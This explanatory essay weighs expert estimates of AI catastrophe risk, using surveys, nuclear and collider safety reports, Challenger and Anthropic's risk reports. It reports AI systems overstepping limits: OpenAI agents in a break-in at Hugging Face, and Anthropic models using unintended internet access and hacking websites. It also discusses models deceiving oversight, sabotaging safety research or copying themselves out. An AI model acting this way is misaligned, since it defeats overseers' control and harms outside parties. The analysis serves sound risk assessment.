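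Wording matters even more in the questions about timing. In December 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio the survey's authors do not know why. Many respondents probably produced their forecasts on the spot, since people who had worked one out in advance would be unlikely to give answers so far apart.

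AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026. The median for the general extinction question had doubled, from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is a better guide to how much opinion changed, because medians jump like this when people answer in round numbers. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so if about two dozen of them had answered 5% instead, the median for the combined answers would have dropped below 10%.

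These answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the July break-in at Hugging Face. A newer poll by the website Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, reached only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. In the same poll, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points even if the sample was random, and "plausible" can mean almost any probability.

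### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

A few months before the latest AI Impacts survey, Pew Research Center asked experts and the public about AI. According to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the experts were people in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences. These included NeurIPS, one of the main research conferences, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and a trade show, AI & Big Data Expo. Pew emailed 7,933 people and 1,013 took part, some of them after Pew added a $25 gift card. It compared them with 5,410 American adults. The table combines figures from *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) with others from podcaster Robert Wiblin's interview with Pew's Eileen Yam.

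| Pew's surveys, 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Willing to trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% |

Pew's finding that AI experts are optimists, though the public doesn't share their optimism, is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that half of them see at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. Both organisations invited authors from the 2023 NeurIPS conference, so some of the same people may have answered both surveys. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who expects a 70% chance of great benefits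 and a 10% chance of extinction can honestly tell Pew that AI's effect will be positive.

Experts can also be out of touch on questions that have nothing to do with forecasting. Nearly 80% of Pew's experts thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said that they did. (The experts may be partly right even here, since people don't always notice the AI in a product.)

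A survey of the researchers closest to the most advanced systems might be more informative, but they are hard to reach. AI Impacts finds survey participants through their publications, and its team thinks staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know better because they see systems first, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected such growth, and the interviews can't show which explanation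 is right.

The non-profit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits the sample is not representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but they don't show how many.

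Self-selection alone can produce very high estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the median initial answer was between 40% and 60%. People who had heard little about the subject gave initial estimates similar to those of people who had heard a great deal. The added assumption probably raised the answers somewhat, and AI had advanced since 2023, but the main reason the answers were so far above the researchers' 5% seems to be that these people had chosen to attend a talk about the danger of AI.

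A milder version of this affects AI safety. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the field as a small world of non-profits mainly concerned about existential risks, and mentions that Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano are married to each other. Both have warned publicly of a loss of control. They may well have reached their views separately, but an outsider who counts their warnings as two independent confirmations is assuming something she can't check.

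Machine-learning researchers are also self-selected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. It isn't obvious in which direction this biases their answers about extinction. A researcher who expects AI to become extremely capable has more reason than a sceptical colleague to think it could be dangerous, but also more reason to want to keep building it.

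### Agreeing on a finding, a priority or a probability

Agreement is much stronger in climate science. In 2013 John Cook of the University of Queensland and his colleagues reviewed the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers. Of the abstracts that took a position on the cause of global warming, 97% attributed it to human activity.

The consensus that humans are warming the climate is a consensus on a finding. It deserves trust mainly because the measurements behind it could have come out differently, and less because of how many scientists share it. For example, if a brighter sun were responsible, the stratosphere should have warmed along with the ground, but satellites and weather balloons show that it has cooled. A climate scientist who found the opposite would have had a strong career incentive to publish it. In Goldman's terms, climate scientists would have been much less likely to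 agree if the claim had been false.

Even climate scientists agree less about the amount of warming than about its cause. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Economists who accept these findings still disagree about how high a carbon tax should be.

AI researchers have no evidence about extinction comparable to the stratosphere measurement. The best-known sign of agreement among them is a statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The one-sentence statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not.

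The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement was meant to make this easier. It probably did, since a researcher who was afraid of looking foolish could now point to two Turing Award winners who had signed it. But the statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% could sign it along with people who put it at 90%, which helps to explain why so many did. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

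Agreeing with the statement takes no expertise. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did. The signatures are better evidence than the poll only if the signatories had reasons that the voters lacked, and the statement gives no reasons.

Agreement about priorities is often mistaken for agreement about probabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. Part of the evidence is the 2023 statement, which supports a claim about priorities, at least among those who signed. But the proposal also cites the finding that 38% of researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance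 of an "extremely bad" outcome. The other 62%, a majority, gave a lower figure, so the finding does not show that the field agrees on a 10% risk.

Experts can agree about priorities and still disagree about policy. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety, but they disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic with faster progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed. A government that consulted them would find strong support for funding safety research but little guidance on whether to slow AI companies down.

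### Panels that try to agree

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. The panel judged that 18 of the risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, the estimates for five risks stayed above 10%, and those for all 24 stayed above 5%.

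These numbers look far more alarming than the AI Impacts medians, but the threshold for "catastrophe" is much lower here. The term includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005), or severe civilisation-scale harm to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that small changes to the thresholds could have moved individual risks above or below 10%.

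The figures also don't combine into one. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%.

If the risks overlapped completely, the combined figure could be as low as 21.5%. They do overlap, since an AI-designed virus would fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, but nobody asked the panel how much. The experts also disagreed about what matters most. When they named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

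Anonymity in a Delphi study makes panellists less likely to defer to whoever is most famous, and reading each other's reasons reduces misunderstandings. But sharing reasons also lets a persuasive mistake reach all 272 people. First-round answers are therefore better for counting independent opinions, and last-round answers for learning what people think after hearing each other's reasons. Many of the panellists are also co-authors of the paper, so its long author list is not a second set of experts endorsing the first.

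Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit in Britain, and Bengio chairs it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They described what the evidence supported and recorded their disagreements, rather than voting or averaging their probabilities.

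The contributors agreed on much about existing systems, including that these were improving quickly at mathematics and programming but still failed at some tasks that look easy. They also judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. The July break-in doesn't refute this, because OpenAI stopped its agents. They recorded that experts disagree about whether future systems could escape permanently, with some finding it implausible and others likely. They gave no single estimate, but the range is more useful to a legislator than an average that few of them would have defended.

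Committees that have to publish a joint text can also agree by choosing words that everyone can accept. The Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence convenes an expert panel every five years. The 2026 panel concluded that risks once seen as "pure science fiction" are now emerging, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. Hinton, who thinks the risks include extinction, could sign that sentence, and so could a colleague worried only about fake videos.

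### Whether the worry is a fringe view

AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that at least half of the thousands of researchers it surveyed gave extinction, or a similar outcome, a probability of 5% or higher. This is its reply to people who dismiss the danger, who sometimes say that only a few cranks believe in it. The reply works if many ordinary AI researchers take the possibility seriously, even if 5% is not the right probability.

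The most obvious objection is the response rate. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the researchers answered, so perhaps the worried ones were keener to reply. Suppose a view is "fringe" if fewer than one researcher in ten holds it, and that exactly 10% of those invited, roughly 2,000 people, would have put the risk at 10% or more. About 760 of them replied, a response rate of 38%, while only about 730 of the other 17,900 gave a usable answer, or 4%. Even at this threshold, worried researchers would have to be nine times as likely to answer as everyone else. This is possible in principle, but when the organisers compared response rates in 2023, they found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. They could not compare worried researchers with unworried ones, since nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think.

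Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the survey's questions on the grounds that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. It also links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The objection about wording has some force, because all four versions of the question asked for percentages. Their similar medians don't show how researchers would have answered if AI Impacts had asked for odds, a change that made an enormous difference to the public's answers. If researchers were even slightly like the public in this respect, the true median could be well below 5%.

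But the survey also included questions that did not ask for probabilities. In December 2024, 46% of the researchers said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 83% said the same about AI making it easier to spread false information. So they did not just give every risk the highest rating. Even if every probability in the survey is wrong, these answers still rebut the charge that only cranks take misaligned AI seriously.

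Researchers who take the risk of extinction seriously may still worry more about other things. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers who named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Someone can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still spend more time worrying about fake news, much as many voters who expect extinction don't list AI among their top political issues. The study used a different sample and method from the survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, but both findings could be true of the same profession, and a reader who has seen only one will have the wrong picture of it.

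## How much an expert assurance is worth when the reasoning may be wrong

In 2008 the European laboratory CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful particle accelerator ever built. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth, and physicists published calculations to show that it would not. A written assurance like this is more useful to outsiders than a survey answer because other experts can check its reasoning, but readers still have to allow for mistakes that nobody has found.

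In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how much to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is wrong. They found that for very small risks, this allowance can matter far more than the calculated figure.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Suppose that experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the chance only if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one. The probability that a reader needs is

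P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound and P(X|¬A) is the chance if it is flawed. The experts have supplied only P(X|A).

Now suppose the reader sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

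The experts calculated a risk of one in a billion, but the risk is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Even if they declared the catastrophe impossible, the risk would hardly fall, because that removes only the part they calculated. Correcting for possible mistakes makes little difference when the calculated risk is larger. A calculated 10%, for example, would become 9.99%.

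Assuming that experts' reasoning is wrong one time in a thousand is not harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. In samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors, which seldom change a conclusion. Nobody has measured the error rate for safety reports, whose authors may well take more care.

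A mistake can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity heats rock. Repeating the arithmetic would have caught NASA's error but not Kelvin's, so a second argument based on different physics usually protects readers better than rechecking the first.

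### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans, as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts. He worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

Their written report, with Cloyd Marvin as a third author, compares how fast nitrogen nuclei reacting in very hot air would release energy with how fast electrons would radiate it away. The reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it. The three physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately assumed an implausibly high rate. Even then, the air lost energy faster than the reaction released it at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 where the margin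 was smallest.

They also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air in the first place. It would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to roughly 100 billion degrees. By the report's figures, that would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The first bomb, which the Army tested in July 1945, fissioned about one kilogram.

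Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that they would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. If a flawed argument would have left a 1% chance of disaster, staying under that limit required 99.97% confidence in the argument. The comparison of rates could hardly justify such confidence, because its safety margin was a factor of 1.6 and one of the reactions had not been measured. The shortage of energy could justify it, because the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of a million.

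Nobody outside the secret project could check any of this before the test. Some accounts, including Hackaday's, date the report to six months before the test, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, the year after. The physicists had done calculations earlier, but the version outsiders can now read was written once the answer was known. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on an internet physics forum, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". The report itself ends less confidently, calling further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

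None of the more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since then has ignited it. By the 3/*n* rule, that record alone rules out only a risk above about 0.6% per explosion, so the case against ignition still depends mainly on the physics.

### The bomb that was too big

In March 1954, weapon designers from the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

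More than half of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers had expected to contribute almost nothing. Under the intense neutron bombardment it broke apart and produced extra fuel. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model because the designers understood the general theory but had left out a reaction.

The people who predicted the yield were as competent as those who had studied atmospheric ignition, and they knew the stakes. But their prediction was a best estimate, so an omitted reaction could easily push the true yield above it. The ignition report gave an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions, which is much safer when the inputs are uncertain. Pessimistic inputs still don't protect against a process missing from the model, and Konopinski and his co-authors admitted that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself.

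### Who checked the colliders

Physicists had already written safety reports for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into strange matter. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk was less than two in a billion per year of operation. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space, and if these produced dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb them and explode more often than astronomers observe.

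Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this calculation. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. (That comparison makes the result look worse than it is, since many errors would be harmless or would overstate the danger.)

Outsiders did find errors. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out mistakes in how different versions of the reports stated the probabilities. A year later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a deeper flaw in the argument from cosmic rays. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival whether such disasters were common or rare. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The collider had been running for five years by then. Its apparent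 safety despite the flawed argument is a reminder that P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster when the safety argument is wrong, may be small.

For the LHC, the worry shifted to black holes. CERN's first safety report, in 2003, relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once, which nobody has observed. Critics objected, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a longer analysis with three arguments. First, several theories predict rapid evaporation. Second, black holes that failed to evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Third, even if both of these arguments failed, dense stars such as white dwarfs would have captured dangerous black holes and been destroyed, yet astronomers see old white dwarfs.

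The five physicists in CERN's safety group, four of whom worked at CERN, based their 2008 report on this work. Mangano was one of the five, so he helped to check his own argument. But a committee of outside scientists then reviewed the report for CERN, and the papers were public, so any physicist could look for a flaw. A layperson could confirm that white dwarfs exist but could not check how fast a black hole would consume one.

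Ord and colleagues praised the three-part argument but thought it insufficient. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of about 1.5 in ten million of a disaster that kills everyone. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure. CERN started the machine anyway. The machine's safe operation doesn't show who was right, because Ord and colleagues also thought disaster was very unlikely.

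*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise concludes that the upper bound on the LHC's risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. This conclusion is useful to a judge who knows no particle physics, because she can still ask who wrote an assessment, who reviewed it and what they stood to lose.

### A thousandfold disagreement at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 and working engineers at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

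Past flights supported the higher figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

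Some engineers were optimistic too. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers estimated it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

Managers also misread warnings as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way through the radius of a rubber seal. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had intended no erosion at all, so every damaged seal was evidence that NASA did not understand the joint.

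Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. Suppose someone had been 99% sure of the managers' argument, and thought the failure rate was 1% if the argument was wrong. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at that rate but only 0.025% at the managers' rate. Because a loss was almost 900 times as likely if the argument was wrong, the accident would have raised their doubt about it from 1% to about 90%. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Nobody could make this correction after an extinction, so any doubts about a safety argument have to count beforehand.

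### Guessing what happens if the argument fails

The formula's obvious weakness, which Ord and colleagues admit, is that nobody knows what value to give P(X|¬A), and different values give very different answers. In the one-in-a-billion example, raising it from one in a thousand to one in a hundred makes the total risk 1 in 100,000. Lowering it to one in a million makes the total two in a billion, close to the experts' original estimate.

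They apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the experts' figure should stand, the risk is still about one in ten million. This answers doubts about the method but not the complaint about guessing, because it uses the same guessed figure of one in a thousand.

The formula is more useful when run backwards, to find what someone has to believe in order to accept the experts' figure. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, someone who puts the risk below two in a billion has to believe that catastrophe would have less than a one-in-a-million chance even if the argument were wrong. That is easy to believe about dropping a pencil, because nobody can suggest how it would end the world. It is harder to believe about a collider, because physicists had proposed mechanisms, though each needed several unconfirmed assumptions.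 Believing it about AI systems far more capable than people would mean dismissing a mechanism that many researchers find plausible.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities for AI by pointing to Challenger, where the engineers had no large statistical trials either. The comparison makes AI forecasts seem better supported than they are, because the safety officer had almost 2,900 rocket flights to count. But the paper is right that when doing nothing is also a choice, somebody has to decide using the available estimates.

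### Confident predictions of doom

The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose that an argument, if sound, makes extinction through AI 99% likely. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% without it. Her estimate should be

0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 71%.

If she thinks a flaw is 90% likely, her estimate falls to about 14%. The correction moves her estimate towards what she would have believed without the argument, which may be far from 50%. An argument with many steps has more places to fail, whether its conclusion is doom or safety.

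Doubt about an expert's reasoning has a larger practical effect when the expert says the risk is low. A risk estimate lowered from 99% to 71%, or even to 14%, is still one that any government would take seriously. But suppose someone is 95% confident in Yann LeCun's argument that engineers will add the necessary safeguards. If the risk is zero when he is right and 5% when he is wrong, the total risk is 0.25%. With 8 billion people alive, that is 20 million expected deaths.

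### What an AI company can put in writing

To match the best of the physicists' reports, an AI company would have to say which systems and which catastrophes its assurance covers. It would have to rule out each route to catastrophe under pessimistic assumptions, and give a further argument that would hold even if the first failed. It would also have to let people with no stake in the company check the evidence.

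Anthropic has tried something like this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial run from October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from their company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic made regular risk reports part of its safety policy in February 2026. The report it published in August is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July.

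*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the report's argument about misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or undermining government decisions. For each, the company argues that harm is unlikely or that its staff would probably detect and stop it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these claims add up to a "very low" risk, but that Anthropic rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. This adjustment is a verbal version of the formula's second term, which NASA's managers left out. Because Anthropic gave no numbers, readers cannot tell how much it allowed for error.

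The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to deceive Anthropic's oversight. If that is false, the absence of observed misbehaviour proves little, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail too. The LHC analysis had separate arguments that could still hold if one failed. Anthropic considers its list of eight routes sufficient mainly because its staff could not think of other important ones. Weinberg saw the same weakness in reactor calculations.

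Some of Anthropic's safeguards had already failed without its noticing. Thezvi points out that in one evaluation its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). So at least one published assurance was based on a false premise.

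Outside review has also found weaknesses in the reasoning. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a separate review of the sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR admitted that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is weak evidence of safety.

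Since April 2026, the policy that Anthropic (2023) first adopted has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. By contrast, a separate group tested every program in the space shuttle's software as an adversary would and treated any error it found as serious, a practice Feynman praised.

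The measurements are getting weaker too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. The misalignment argument covers only the models Anthropic had by mid-July, so the company needs a new one for each more capable system, whereas white dwarfs can still be used as evidence when the next collider is assessed.

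## What forum debate does to arguments about AI

Much of the case that AI could end in catastrophe developed on mailing lists, blogs and internet forums, where anybody could answer and no editor chose what appeared. Physicists made the case for their colliders' safety more formally, in papers that any specialist could check, and Anthropic does the same for its models in company reports.

In the 1990s the main meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote there as a teenager, and so did Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University. In 2006 they began writing on a shared blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started a forum, LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum opened in 2014 and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, in 2018. Transformer's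 *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls LessWrong a de facto gathering place for people who study how to make AI act in line with human values. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists such forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions as four practices that sustain the AI safety community.

### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind and take over the world. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with later material and runs to more than 700 pages.

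Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and plans to keep them secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and hoped to use its inventions to invent more. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community.

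Yudkowsky replied that AI is different because an AI could redesign the mind that does the research. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström examined this reply in a review of the book. As Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, put it, writing may take up 2% of research and the AI's own thinking 90%, but it isn't obvious why one should fizzle out and the other explode. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before. Research would then be

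1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast, which is 1.02 times for the word processor and 10 times for the AI. Ten times is a great deal, but to go further the AI would also have to speed up the remaining 10%, such as building equipment and waiting for experiments. Häggström was unsure whether Yudkowsky had fully answered this, although he found him somewhat more convincing overall.

On 10 December, Hanson complained that there was little core argument to return to. He thought Yudkowsky was predicting that an AI's capability would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected some years of development up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. The next day he added that a rise lasting two years would serve his argument just as well as one lasting a week, so a month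 of debate had at least shown that his case did not depend on the most startling number.

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky did not bring their views together. About fifteen years later, a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores their predictions, put Hanson's probability of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. Yudkowsky counts some futures as doom that Hanson would accept, but their main disagreement was still about how AI would develop. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise finds that the two sides differ mostly about causes and forecasts, and less about morals.

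### Posting, voting and repeating

On a forum, readers vote a post up or down, and its score, called karma, affects how many people see it. On LessWrong, users with a lot of karma can cast stronger votes. Commenters raise objections, often within hours, and the author can reply or edit the post. Later writers link to the post instead of repeating its reasoning.

The 2008 debate shows how quickly this can improve a text. Hanson posted a list of factors that determine how far one competitor can outdo the others, and asked what he had missed. Yudkowsky objected that one sentence misused "friendliness", since an AI could be far more powerful than its rivals and still have benevolent aims. He also suggested several more factors. Hanson reworded the sentence and added many of the suggestions to his list.

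Votes are a less reliable form of criticism, because they also depend on who is reading. The essay *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, posted in August 2023, had 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong, according to a list of links on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. LessWrong now has a separate vote for agreement, so readers can upvote a good comment while disagreeing with its conclusion.

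Repetition tends to favour the version of an argument that is easiest to tell. In 1996 Yudkowsky noted that computing speed doubled every two years, and asked what would happen once computers did the research. The next doubling would take two years, the one after that one year, then six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). Häggström often used this argument to introduce the subject but came to think that using it was a mistake, because an intelligent listener can easily refute it and then conclude that the whole idea is wrong. Yudkowsky had distanced himself from it by 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the 2008 debate, also finds that the positions people remember differ from those the two men took.

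### Why arguing with others can help

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a general reason to expect good results from public argument. In a 2011 paper, they proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and judge their arguments. On this theory, people are biased and lazy when they argue for their own side, since a listener will object if an argument is too weak. They are more demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments.

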